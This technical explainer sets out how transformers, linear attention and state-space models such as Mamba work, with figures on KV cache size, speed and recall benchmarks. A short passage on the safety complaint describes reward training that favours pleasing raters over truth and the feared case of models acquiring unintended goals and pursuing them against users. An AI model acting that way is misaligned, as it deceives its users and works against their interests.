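# Alternatives to the transformer: claims of safety and efficiency, and why few have been adopted commercially

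## What does a transformer do, and what do its critics want to change?

A transformer is a neural network that processes text by alternating between attention, which passes information between words, and feed-forward layers, which process each word separately. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the design in 2017 for machine translation. Nearly every leading language model now uses it, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Proposals to replace it have come from engineers who want models that cost less to run on long texts, and from researchers who worry about AI safety and want models whose behaviour people can predict and check. The two groups often object to different parts of the transformer.

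### How the network turns text into a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Llama 3 models, which Meta described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), have a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and a token covers 3.94 characters of English on average. The smallest of them has 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers and passes these vectors through 32 layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part.

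Attention works like a soft lookup. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. The query serves as a search term, the key as the label to match it against, and the value as the content that a match returns. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, wrote the operation as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

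where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of one key. The product QKᵀ holds a score for every pair of tokens. Softmax exponentiates the scores in a row and divides each by their sum, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose a token's scaled scores against three tokens are 2, 1 and 0. The weights come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the token receives a mixture of the three values in those proportions. Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a workable range: if the entries of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their product has variance d, and very large scores would push softmax into a region where the training signal almost vanishes.

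In a model that writes text, a mask blocks every score against a later token, so each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. Attention is called "full" when each token can draw on all the earlier ones. A layer runs several of these lookups, called "heads", in parallel, each with different learned matrices. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 heads in every layer.

The feed-forward part processes each token's vector separately. It expands the vector (to 14,336 numbers in the same Llama model), applies a simple nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to 4,096. In a mixture-of-experts model, each of these layers holds many feed-forward networks, and a small learned router sends each token through only a few of them. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses 104 billion for each token, according to *The Evolution of Attention in Large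 Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026).

After the last layer, the network converts a token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Pre-training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text; formally, it minimises the sum of −log p(token | earlier tokens) over an enormous body of text. Because the whole text is available in advance and the mask hides what comes later, one pass through the network yields a prediction at every position. Older recurrent networks carried a running memory from word to word, so they had to process a sentence step by step. This parallelism was a large part of Vaswani and colleagues' case for their design. Their bigger model trained for three and a half days on eight graphics chips and beat the best earlier English-to-German systems by more than 2 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with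 human translations.

Pre-training produces a model that continues text. Developers then turn it into an assistant, usually by training it first on examples of good answers and then with rewards. In the second stage, the model writes answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable. The score may come from a second model trained to predict human raters' preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

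### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

A trained model handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, running the network once for each new token.

During prefill, attention's work grows with the square of the prompt's length. The first token needs one score, the second needs two, and the n-th needs n, which makes n(n + 1)/2 scores per head in every layer. Doubling the prompt therefore roughly quadruples the work. This looked harmless in 2017. Vaswani and colleagues put the work of an attention layer at the order of n²·d for n tokens and vectors of width d, against n·d² for a recurrent layer, so attention took less computation when n was smaller than d. Their base model used vectors of 512 numbers, and sentences rarely had that many tokens. For a prompt of 131,072 tokens in a model with vectors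 of 4,096 numbers, the same formulas put attention's work at 32 times that of a recurrent layer.

Computing the scores is only part of a transformer's arithmetic, though. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, estimates that the ratio of the arithmetic for comparing tokens to all the other matrix arithmetic in training is T/8D, where T is the length of the text in tokens and D is the width of the vectors. With vectors of about 8,000 numbers, the comparisons take more arithmetic than the rest only beyond about 64,000 tokens. At a million tokens they would take about sixteen times as much. So although the arithmetic of attention grows with the square of the text's length in every transformer, it is a large burden only in those that process long texts. Full attention also no longer needs memory that grows with the square of the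 length, because a technique called FlashAttention computes the softmax in blocks and never stores the full table of scores.

Decode has a different problem. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the answer grows, so the system keeps them instead of computing them again at every step. This store is the KV cache. Without it, writing n tokens would take attention work of the order of n³; with it, the order is n². The price is memory, and Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give the amount for one request as

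2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Take a model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2-byte numbers, which are the dimensions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each token adds 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB.

| Tokens in the text | Scores per head and layer in prefill | KV cache |
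|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 34 million | 1 GiB |
| 131,072 | 8.6 billion | 16 GiB |
| 1,048,576 | 550 billion | 128 GiB |

From the middle row to the last, the text and the cache each grow eightfold, while the number of scores grows sixty-four-fold. At 131,072 tokens, the cache for a single conversation takes up about as much memory as the model itself. At a million tokens, it exceeds the 80 GB of memory on each of the H100 chips Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model.

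The size of the cache limits how many customers one chip can serve at once. Ignoring overheads, an 80 GB chip that holds the model's 16 GB of parameters has room for three conversations of 131,072 tokens, or more than two hundred of 2,048 tokens. Larger models need more cache per token. Li and colleagues calculate 320 KiB per token for a typical model with 70 billion parameters, so a hundred simultaneous requests of about 32,000 tokens each need almost 1 TiB.

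Besides taking up memory, the cache has to be read in full at every decode step. Providers normally batch many requests together so that they can share each read of the model's parameters, but they can't share reads of the cache in this way because each request has its own. As *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, memory bandwidth therefore limits attention during decode whatever the batch size. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* estimates that attention in decode performs about one arithmetic operation for each byte it reads, while Google's TPU v5e chip needs about 240 to keep its arithmetic units busy. Longer answers require more reading, with a prompt of S tokens and an answer of T tokens requiring TS + T(T − 1)/2 cached positions to be read in total. By Li and colleagues' figures, a 70-billion-parameter model that writes 32,000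 tokens after a 128,000-token prompt reads around 1.5 petabytes. Models that reason at length before they answer do write outputs of roughly that length.

Transformer designers have already reduced the size of the cache. The Llama model in the example has 32 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, because each group of four query heads shares one set of keys and values. Without this sharing, called grouped-query attention, the 16 GiB in the table would be 64 GiB. A smaller cache also allows larger batches, which raise output. By the textbook's estimate, an older model, Llama 2-13B, running on eight TPU chips with its original cache could in theory produce 788 tokens a second at a batch size of 16, about the most that fits in memory. With a cache one fifth the size, a batch of 64 fits and theoretical output rises to 3,757 tokens a second. A replacement for attention now has to compete with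 transformers that already have much of the easy saving.

### Two complaints

These numbers explain why critics call transformers inefficient. In *Challenging Quadratic Attention*, Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025) call the quadratic complexity of attention a significant bottleneck as texts grow longer. They think models built purely on attention may soon face a serious challenge, especially in specialised domains and on small devices. Tan and colleagues add that a longer context window does not guarantee that the model uses distant text reliably, since more candidates for retrieval also mean more interference between them. The efficiency argument is strong for long documents, long chains of reasoning and services with many users at once, but weak for short chats, where the feed-forward layers and the reading of parameters use most of the computing resources.

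One of the two parts of the safety complaint is that transformers are opaque. Vaswani and colleagues hoped that attention "could yield more interpretable models", and they showed heads whose weights appeared to follow the grammar of a sentence. But attention weights show only which tokens a head took its values from, not what those values represent or what the feed-forward layers then did with them. By the textbook's count, the feed-forward layers hold about three quarters of the parameters in a typical transformer. There are also many attention weights to inspect, since the small Llama model produces 1,024 tables of them for every text, one per head. And no engineer wrote the parameters, so there is no specification to check them against.

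The other part concerns what training teaches. Training a model to predict human text favours imitating people, including people who deceive. Training it by reward favours whatever earns a high score, and a rater can approve an answer that isn't true. Some researchers fear that a sufficiently capable system trained this way would acquire goals nobody intended and pursue them against its users' interests, though this theory is disputed.

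Both parts of the safety complaint would also apply to a model without attention. A recurrent network with the same number of parameters, the same training text and the same rewards would also be a mass of numbers that nobody wrote, and its training would have given it the same incentives to imitate and to please. A new way of moving information between tokens could therefore fully resolve the cost complaint without addressing the safety complaint. A developer could also change what a model is trained to do while keeping every attention layer.

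### Three levels at which a design can differ

Alternative designs can therefore be sorted by what they replace. One level is token mixing, which moves information from one token to another. Sparse attention compares each token with a selected subset of earlier tokens. Linear attention and state-space models, of which Mamba is the best-known family, go further and carry earlier text in a recurrent state, a fixed-size memory that the model updates at each token. Work at this level mostly addresses the complaint about cost.

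Another level is the order in which the model generates its output and the objective it is trained on. Nearly all commercial language models are autoregressive, meaning they produce one token at a time, each conditioned on those before it. A diffusion language model instead fills in or refines many tokens at once over several passes. Changes at this level are usually meant to increase speed, although a different objective could also affect safety.

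The last level is the whole system around the network. Some researchers want to build on a world model, a learned model that predicts how actions change a situation, and have a separate planner search through its predictions. Yoshua Bengio and his organisation LawZero propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without having goals of its own. Most designs that proponents recommend for their safety belong at this level, and many could use a transformer as a component.

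A design can depart from the standard transformer in one respect and follow it in another. LLaDA, a diffusion language model, does not generate text from left to right. But Raschka, who writes about the internals of language models, notes in *Beyond Standard LLMs* that it uses the architecture of Llama 3 without the mask that hides later tokens. Qwen3-Next, from the Chinese company Alibaba, still generates one token after another, but three of every four layers use linear attention instead of full attention. Raschka regards it as a transformer with state-space components and certain similar hybrids as state-space models with transformer components, though he concedes that one could put them all in a single category.

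This ambiguity affects any count of "non-transformer" models. Tan and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, classified 58 releases from 2022 to September 2026 and labelled 26 of them hybrid. That label includes models that have no recurrent layer and only alternate between attention over a short window and attention over the whole text. They separately list the attention layers of eleven of the strongest open-weight models as of September 22, 2026. If a non-transformer is a model without any attention, the list contains none. If one linear-attention layer is enough, it contains five. If the term covers any model that doesn't use full attention in every layer, it contains ten, which is every model except K2-Horizon.

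## How do recurrent and state-space models replace attention?

Linear-attention and state-space layers keep a fixed-size recurrent state instead of a KV cache. The idea is older than the transformer. Recurrent networks led language processing until 2017 and lost that position largely because they were slow to train.

### Why the older recurrent networks lost

A classic recurrent network carries a vector h through the text. At each word it computes

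h ← f(W h + U x)

where x is the word's vector, W and U are learned matrices, f is a nonlinear function such as tanh, and the arrow means that the right-hand side replaces h. Because f distorts the result at every step, no formula leads to the state after word 1,000 without passing through the 999 states before it. A chip that can perform thousands of multiplications at once must still take 1,000 consecutive steps, where a transformer needs a single pass.

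Fichtl and colleagues list two more faults. The training signal tends to vanish or explode as it passes back through many steps, and h has the same capacity for a novel as for a sentence. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) of 1997 made the signal less prone to vanish by adding gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply parts of the memory to control how much is kept at each step. But an LSTM computes its gates partly from its previous state, so training remained sequential. Most of the recent designs keep the gates but compute them from the input alone. They also drop the nonlinear function from the state update and enlarge the state from a vector to a matrix.

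### From attention to a running sum

For a single token i, the formula for full attention is

oᵢ = Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d)

Softmax attention has to keep every key because it takes the exponential of the product of a query and a key. The model can't compute that exponential until it has both, so it must compare each new query with all the earlier keys.

Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced the exponential with a plain product, φ(qᵢ)·φ(kⱼ), where φ is a simple function that makes every entry of a vector positive. The top of the fraction then becomes Σⱼ vⱼ (φ(kⱼ)·φ(qᵢ)), and because matrix multiplication allows regrouping, this equals

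(Σⱼ vⱼ φ(kⱼ)ᵀ) φ(qᵢ)

The bracket no longer contains the query. The model can therefore build it up as it reads and throw the individual keys and values away. If k and q stand for the vectors after φ, and S for the matrix in the bracket, the whole layer is

S ← S + v kᵀ, o = S q

The term v kᵀ is a table whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of v times the b-th number of k. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, S holds 16,384 numbers whether the model has read ten tokens or a million. The work per token is also constant, so the total work grows in proportion to the length of the text. Katharopoulos and colleagues also kept a running total for the denominator, but recent models usually leave it out, and many also drop φ.

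To see why this works as a lookup, suppose S holds two key-value pairs whose keys have length 1. Reading with the first key gives v₁(k₁·k₁) + v₂(k₂·k₁). The first dot product is 1. If the keys are perpendicular, the second is 0 and the result is exactly v₁. If the keys overlap, the result also includes some of v₂. A space of 128 dimensions has only 128 mutually perpendicular directions, so in a long text some keys must overlap, which causes recall failures.

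Linear attention is therefore a different function from softmax attention. A φ that reproduced the exponential exactly would need infinitely many dimensions. In a speech-recognition test by Katharopoulos and colleagues, the linear model completed each pass through the training data more than three times as fast, but it got 8.1% of speech sounds wrong, compared with 5.1% for softmax attention.

### Adding a way to forget

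The plain rule never removes anything from S. *Kimi K3* (2026), a primer from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that the numbers in S can grow without limit and that old and new information blur together. The sum is also the same whatever order its terms were added in, so S alone doesn't show which fact came later.

RetNet, a 2023 design, multiplies the old state by a constant slightly below 1 before adding the new pair:

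S ← γS + v kᵀ

A pair stored m tokens ago now has the weight γᵐ. With γ = 0.99, the weight halves in 69 tokens and falls to about 0.004% after 1,000. The decay limits the growth and makes order matter. RWKV-4, from an open-source family of recurrent language models, used a related scheme in the same year that learned a separate decay rate for each channel (coordinate) of its vectors.

A constant rate has an obvious weakness, which is that a phone number fades as fast as a filler word. Gated linear attention computes the decay from each token instead:

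S ← S Diag(α) + v kᵀ

Here α is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each coordinate of the key, and Diag(α) is the matrix with those numbers on its diagonal. Because α depends on the token and not on S, a chip can compute the gates for a whole text at once, which it can't do for an LSTM. Fichtl and colleagues report that a gated model trained on texts of 2,000 tokens showed no significant loss of prediction quality on texts of more than 20,000. That is good evidence that the decay stays stable on texts longer than those used in training, though a model can predict the next word well while retaining little information from 20,000 tokens earlier. The matrix-memory layer of xLSTM, a 2024 redesign of the LSTM, also belongs to this group, with a single decay number for each head.

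### State-space models and selection

State-space models reached almost the same formula from control theory, where engineers describe a physical system by a hidden state h that changes continuously with an input x:

dh/dt = A h + B x, y = C·h

Text comes in separate tokens, so a language model needs a version that moves in steps. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write the version used in the first two Mamba models as

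h ← exp(ΔA) h + ΔB x, y = C·h

where Δ is the length of the step and A is negative, so that exp(ΔA) lies between 0 and 1 and acts as a decay.

In S4, an influential model of this kind from 2022, A, B, C and Δ are the same for every token. Each output is therefore a fixed weighted sum of past inputs, and Fourier transforms can compute all the outputs together in O(n log n) time. But a word's weight then depends only on how long ago it appeared, not on which word it is. This is a bigger problem for language than for audio, because one name in a text may matter more than the fifty words around it.

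Mamba, released in 2023, computes Δ, B and C from the current token, a property known as selection. If A = −1, a token that produces Δ = 0.01 keeps 99% of the old state and adds its own input at a weight of 0.01, so the model almost skips it. With Δ = 2, only 13.5% of the old state remains, and the new input has a weight of 2. Training can teach the model to give filler words a small Δ and a change of subject a large one. Lahoti and colleagues credit selection with narrowing the gap between recurrent models and attention on language.

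Selection ruled out the Fourier method, but the linear update allows another shortcut. If one token changes the state from h to a₁h + b₁, and the next multiplies the result by a₂ and adds b₂, the two together change h to a₂a₁h + (a₂b₁ + b₂), which has the same form as a single update. A chip can therefore combine the updates of neighbouring tokens in pairs, then combine those pairs, and reach the state after 1,024 tokens in ten rounds. A classic recurrent network cannot merge updates this way because it applies tanh at every step.

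Mamba-2, from 2024, went further and restricted A to a single number per head. With x in the role of the value, ΔB in that of the key and C in that of the query, its update becomes S ← αS + v kᵀ, which is linear attention with a decay that depends on the token. The outputs for a whole text then have a compact form:

Y = (L ⊙ QKᵀ) V

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two tables entry by entry. L is a mask whose entry for tokens i and j is the product of all the decays between them, or 0 if j comes after i. If every decay is 1, L contains only ones and zeros, and the formula is plain linear attention. If every decay equals γ, the formula is RetNet's rule without the rotation RetNet applies to queries and keys. Full attention has the same general form, softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V, but uses softmax instead of the mask.

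This equivalence covers only one class of state-space models. The first Mamba has a separate decay for each entry of the state, so no single mask describes it. According to Lahoti and colleagues, Mamba-2 gave up some expressive power for simpler and faster training, and it performed worse than the first Mamba at the same inference budget.

### Training in chunks

The recurrent form and the mask form give the same outputs at different costs. The recurrent form needs little arithmetic but as many consecutive steps as there are tokens. With the mask form, a chip can process all tokens at once, but it has to compute a score for every pair. Modern recurrent models mix the two. RetNet already had a version of this method, and Mamba-2 made it the standard way to train state-space layers:

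1. Cut the text into chunks of, say, 128 tokens.
2. Within every chunk, use the mask form to compute how its tokens affect one another. All chunks can go through this step in parallel.
3. Compute what each chunk as a whole adds to S.
4. Pass S from chunk to chunk, and add to each token's output what its query reads from the state that entered its chunk.

Lahoti and colleagues count about 2TC(N + P) operations inside the chunks and 4TNP for building, passing on and reading the state, where T is the number of tokens, C is the chunk length, and each key has N numbers and each value P. When C, N and P are equal, the total is 8TN². For 131,072 tokens and N = 128, that is 17 billion operations per head. Treating the whole text as one chunk would take 8.8 trillion by the same count, about 500 times as many. Chunking also cuts the number of consecutive steps from 131,072 to 1,024, and nearly all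 the work consists of matrix multiplications, which graphics chips do fastest. The sequential training that led people to abandon older recurrent networks is therefore no longer a serious obstacle.

The same method handles the prompt when a trained model is in use. The model switches to the recurrent form to write its answer.

### Overwriting instead of adding

Decay still leaves a problem with facts that change. Suppose a text places a meeting in room 3 and later moves it to room 7, and both mentions produce the same key. The additive rule stores 3 + 7, so a lookup returns 10. Decay shrinks the outdated 3, but it also shrinks every unrelated entry.

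DeltaNet, which researchers proposed in 2021, has a different update, the delta rule. The layer reads what S currently returns for the key, compares this with the new value and writes only the difference:

S ← S − β(S k − v) kᵀ

The number β, computed from the token, sets how much of the error is corrected. If β = 1 and the key has length 1, reading with that key then returns exactly v. Entries under perpendicular keys don't change. SemiAnalysis explains the rule as a step of gradient descent on the error ½‖S k − v‖², the same kind of adjustment used to train neural networks. In effect, each layer fits a small model to the text's key-value pairs as it processes the text.

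The delta rule makes parallel training harder because each correction depends on the state left by all the earlier ones. But the update is still linear in S and can be written as S ← S(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Within a chunk, a triangular matrix describes how later corrections depend on earlier ones, and inverting it yields all the corrections at once. Work in 2024 turned this into an efficient training method, three years after the rule appeared. FlashKDA, a set of kernels from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, runs the inversions for all chunks in parallel and then passes the state through the chunks in order.

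Gated DeltaNet (2025) combines the delta rule with a decay α that applies to the whole state, so the model can correct one entry and can also clear the memory when the subject changes. But a single α can't clear one part of the memory and keep another. Kimi Delta Attention, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, introduced at Moonshot, gives each key coordinate its own decay. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) writes the update in a form equivalent to

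S ← S D − β(S D k − v) kᵀ, with D = Diag(α)

The layer first decays each coordinate at its own rate, then corrects what remains. If all entries of α are equal, the rule is the same as Gated DeltaNet's.

To see how the rules differ, suppose each value is a single number and S holds 3, 5 and 8 under three perpendicular keys, each along one coordinate axis. A token then arrives with the key for 3 and the new value 7.

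| Rule | Under the key that held 3 | Under the key that held 5 | Under the key that held 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Decay of 0.5 | 8.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Delta rule, β = 1 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Gated DeltaNet, decay of 0.5, β = 1 | 7 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Kimi Delta Attention, decays of 1, 1 and 0.5, β = 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

Only the last rule updates the changed fact, keeps the 5 and fades the 8. In this example, gated linear attention could erase the old 3 by setting one gate to zero. But real keys usually spread over many coordinates, and a gate can only erase along a coordinate axis, whereas the delta rule can erase along any direction.

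Trained models do use the freedom to give channels different decay rates. *Systolic Linear Attention* (2026) reports how long the channels of Moonshot's 48-billion-parameter Kimi Linear model retain information. The forgetting time at the 95th percentile is about 170 times the median, and at the 99.9th percentile it is more than 200,000 times the median. Most channels therefore forget very quickly, while a small minority retain information for a long time. A head with a single decay rate could not produce such a spread among its channels.

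Kimi Delta Attention still has only one β per head, so it corrects every coordinate with equal strength. RWKV-7, a 2025 version of RWKV, combines per-channel decay with a generalised delta rule that lets the strength of erasure vary by channel too.

### Mamba-3 and states that rotate

All the decays so far lie between 0 and 1, which rules out some simple computations, such as tracking whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones (its parity). A model that tracks parity in a single state has to flip the state's sign at every 1. It can do this by rotating a two-number state by 180 degrees, but not by multiplying the state by a positive number.

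Mamba-3, which Lahoti and colleagues published in March 2026, adds such rotations. Its state consists of pairs of numbers, and the model rotates each pair by an angle computed from the current token. In practice it rotates the keys and queries instead of the state, which gives the same result with little extra computation. Many transformers encode word order with similar rotations, but their angles depend only on position. Lahoti and colleagues trained small models on strings of up to 160 bits and tested them on strings of 256 bits. Mamba-3 scored 100% on parity, while Mamba-2 did no better than guessing.

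Mamba-3 also writes to the state differently from Mamba-2. Each update blends the current token's input with the previous token's, in proportions the model computes. This made it possible to remove a small layer, common in recurrent models, that mixes each token with its nearest neighbours. An optional variant lets each token write a combination of four key-value pairs instead of one. This requires up to four times as much arithmetic per token in the recurrent update but adds little time, because moving the state in and out of memory takes longer than computing with it.

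Lahoti and colleagues compared these designs by training models of 1.5 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens. Average accuracy on seven standard tests was 55.4% for a transformer, 55.7% for Mamba-2, 55.8% for Gated DeltaNet and 56.4% for Mamba-3, or 57.6% with the four-pair option. The comparison is fair but small, and the models trained on texts of about 2,000 tokens, a length at which attention's use of computation and memory hardly matters. The transformer remained clearly better at extracting facts from documents.

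The delta-rule family can gain rotations too. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) showed that Kimi Delta Attention can't rotate its state as long as its gates are non-negative. If the gates can go down to −1 and β up to 2, a gate can reflect the state along one axis and the delta rule can reflect it along another, and two reflections make a rotation. The modified version kept 96 to 97% of the original's throughput and extrapolated better to long sequences in tracking tasks. In ordinary language modelling with 1.3 billion parameters, it only matched the original, so the value of rotation for everyday text remains unproven.

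### How much memory a fixed state saves

Consider a purely recurrent model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, in which each head has a state of 128 by 128 numbers and each number takes 2 bytes. The state occupies

32 × 32 × 128 × 128 × 2 = 33,554,432 bytes, or 32 MiB

at any length of text. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model needs 128 KiB of KV cache per token, so its cache reaches 32 MiB after 256 tokens. Below that length the recurrent model uses more memory. At 131,072 tokens, the cache is 512 times the size of the state, and at a million tokens it is 4,096 times the size. The 80 GB chip that could hold three conversations of 131,072 tokens with a KV cache has room for about 1,900 of any length with the fixed state, again ignoring overheads.

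Kernels often keep the state in 4-byte numbers, because rounding errors could otherwise build up over thousands of updates. This doubles the state from 32 MiB to 64 MiB, which reduces the saving. Moonshot's kernel uses 4-byte numbers, according to SemiAnalysis.

Recurrent models also complicate prefix caching, in which a server stores its work on a prompt and reuses it when another request begins with the same text. If a request shares only the first 5,000 tokens, the server can use those entries in a KV cache and ignore the rest. A recurrent state merges all the tokens processed so far, so the server needs a copy saved no later than the point where the two texts diverge. Saving a copy at every token of a 131,072-token text would take 4 TiB in the example above, far more than the cache it was meant to replace. For Kimi K3, the serving program vLLM therefore saves the state roughly every 32,000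 tokens and at the end of each prompt. SemiAnalysis concludes that the memory use of linear attention isn't constant in practice, but four or five copies of 64 MiB still take far less memory than a 16 GiB cache.

### Claimed and measured speeds

The speedups claimed when new architectures are introduced have often depended on the baseline. Katharopoulos and colleagues reported that their linear transformer could be 4,000 times faster than a standard one. They measured this by generating small colour images one value at a time, with 3,072 values per image, and their baseline transformer recomputed all its keys and values at every step. Their appendix adds a transformer with a KV cache, and the linear model was about 56 times faster than that. Most of this advantage came from batching, since the linear model's small state let it generate many images at once. Generating a single image on a GPU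 took the linear model 61 seconds and the cached transformer 70.

Zhang and colleagues claimed that Kimi Linear has up to 6 times the decoding throughput of full attention at a million tokens, and the paper reports a speed-up of just under 4 times at 128,000 tokens. The model is a hybrid with full attention in every fourth layer, so the claimed reduction in KV cache of up to 75% is the share of layers that have no cache. These are a developer's figures for its own product, and the abstract doesn't specify the chip or batch size.

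The 2026 measurements by Lahoti and colleagues are more informative because their set-up is explicit. They used one Nvidia H100 chip with 80 GB of memory and a batch of 128 requests. Each model processed a prompt and then generated an equal number of tokens. The transformer was Llama-3.2-1B, run on vLLM, and the Mamba-3 model was the basic version with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Tokens read, and again written | Llama, reading only | Mamba-3, reading only | Llama, reading and writing | Mamba-3, reading and writing |
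|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.26 s | 0.51 s | 4.45 s | 4.39 s |
| 4,096 | 2.08 s | 4.01 s | 58.64 s | 35.11 s |
| 16,384 | 12.17 s | 16.22 s | 976.50 s | 140.61 s |

Mamba-3 and the transformer run at about the same speed at 512 tokens, but at 16,384 tokens Mamba-3 is almost seven times as fast, despite having more parameters. The transformer's figures at that length are estimates, because its cache for 128 requests did not fit on the chip. Lahoti and colleagues timed 16 requests and multiplied by eight. The choice of update rule makes little difference to speed. At 16,384 tokens, Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2 and both versions of Mamba-3 took between 141 and 152 seconds, so developers can choose among them on quality.

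Mamba-3's advantage in this test comes entirely from generating output faster. The transformer processes prompts faster at every length tested, from about 2 times as fast at 512 tokens to 1.3 times as fast at 16,384. A customer's gain therefore depends on the ratio of input to output, and not every service handles equal amounts of each. In the coding-agent sessions that SemiAnalysis uses for its benchmarks, the median turn has 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output.

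## What does a fixed-size memory lose?

A recurrent state never grows, so when the input is long enough, it must lose information that a KV cache would keep. In theory, models of practical size reach that point only with very long inputs, but trained models reach their limits much earlier. Both recurrent models and transformers also fail at some tasks for reasons unrelated to memory size.

### How much text fits in a state?

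The simplest test of memory is copying, in which the model reads a string of n tokens and then repeats it. If each token can be any of V words, there are Vⁿ possible strings, and telling them apart takes n log₂ V bits. A recurrent model writes its copy from its state alone, so two strings that leave it in the same state produce the same copy, which is wrong for at least one of them. A state of b bits can take 2ᵇ values, so the model can copy at most 2ᵇ strings correctly.

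*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves this. If all strings are equally likely and the state has fewer than n log₂ V − 1 bits, the model gets more than half of them wrong, however many parameters it has and however much it computes at each step. But ordinary text is partly predictable, so a state of a given size can hold more of it.

Jelassi and colleagues also proved that a two-layer transformer can copy random strings almost without error, and that its width needs to grow only with the logarithm of their length. The transformer takes the last few tokens it has written, finds the same sequence in the original and outputs the token that came next. Its KV cache still grows with the length of the string, but the counting argument implies that no design could copy random strings with much less memory.

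The bound is loose for real models. The recurrent model from the previous section has a 32 MiB state, which is 268 million bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so the argument rules out perfect copying only for sequences longer than roughly 16 million tokens.

Interference between overlapping keys begins much sooner. Suppose the keys in a linear-attention layer are random vectors of length 1 with 128 entries, and the values are unrelated vectors, also of length 1. The dot product of two such keys averages 0, with a typical size of 1/√128, or about 0.09. Reading one of N stored pairs then returns the right value plus the N − 1 others, each multiplied by about 0.09 with a random sign. The sum of these random contributions grows with the square root of their number, so the interference is about √(N/128) times as large as the right value. It is about a quarter as large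 with 8 pairs, half as large with 32, and equally large with 128.

Recall doesn't stop at that point. A later layer can often still pick the right value if it only has to choose among a few known ones, because the noise points in a random direction. Models also have many heads, and training can produce keys that overlap less than random ones. The delta rule reduces interference further. But no update rule can store more than 128 arbitrary values exactly in the state of one such head. Among 129 keys with 128 entries each, at least one is a weighted sum of the others, and reading the state with that key returns the same weighted sum of their values.

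### What happens in trained models

The early evidence came from small models. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the same data and compared their perplexity. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Among models of about 360 million parameters, the transformer scored 9.44 and RWKV 9.79, which looks like a small difference.

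Arora and colleagues then separated the tokens that complete a word pair already seen in the same text but rare in the training data, such as the surname of a person mentioned earlier. Predicting them takes associative recall, which means retrieving an item that the text has paired with a given cue. On these tokens the transformer's perplexity was 1.98 and RWKV's was 3.82, while on all the others RWKV was slightly better. Such tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for an average of 82% of the gap between the attention-free designs and the transformer. A transformer with 70 million parameters predicted them better than a 1.4-billion-parameter Hyena, a model that mixes tokens through long learned filters.

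Designers had missed the problem because their tests included only one question per text, always at the same position and with a tiny vocabulary. According to Arora and colleagues, the attention-free models in the comparison relied on filters fixed in training, which can't adapt to the distance between two mentions in a particular text. Mamba's selection mechanism was meant to remove that restriction.

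Jelassi and colleagues found that Mamba still struggled with copying and looking up text. They trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters, and the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba. When the training strings had at most 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the test strings got longer, while a transformer with a position encoding designed for the task was almost perfect at 1,000 letters. They also gave pretrained models a phone book and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, even though the Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting ordinary text.

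These models were small by commercial standards. Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, ran the comparison at Nvidia with about 8 billion parameters and the same training data for every design. Their hybrid had 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 attention layers and 28 feed-forward layers. These are the scores after training on 3.5 trillion tokens, with texts of up to 4,096 tokens:

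| Test | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 standard tasks | 53.2 | 54.7 | 55.8 |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, with five worked examples | 50.1 | 48.7 | 53.6 |
| Average of 9 tasks on long documents | 40.7 | 34.3 | 40.8 |
| Average of 13 synthetic tasks, mostly retrieval | 77.6 | 52.1 | 82.0 |

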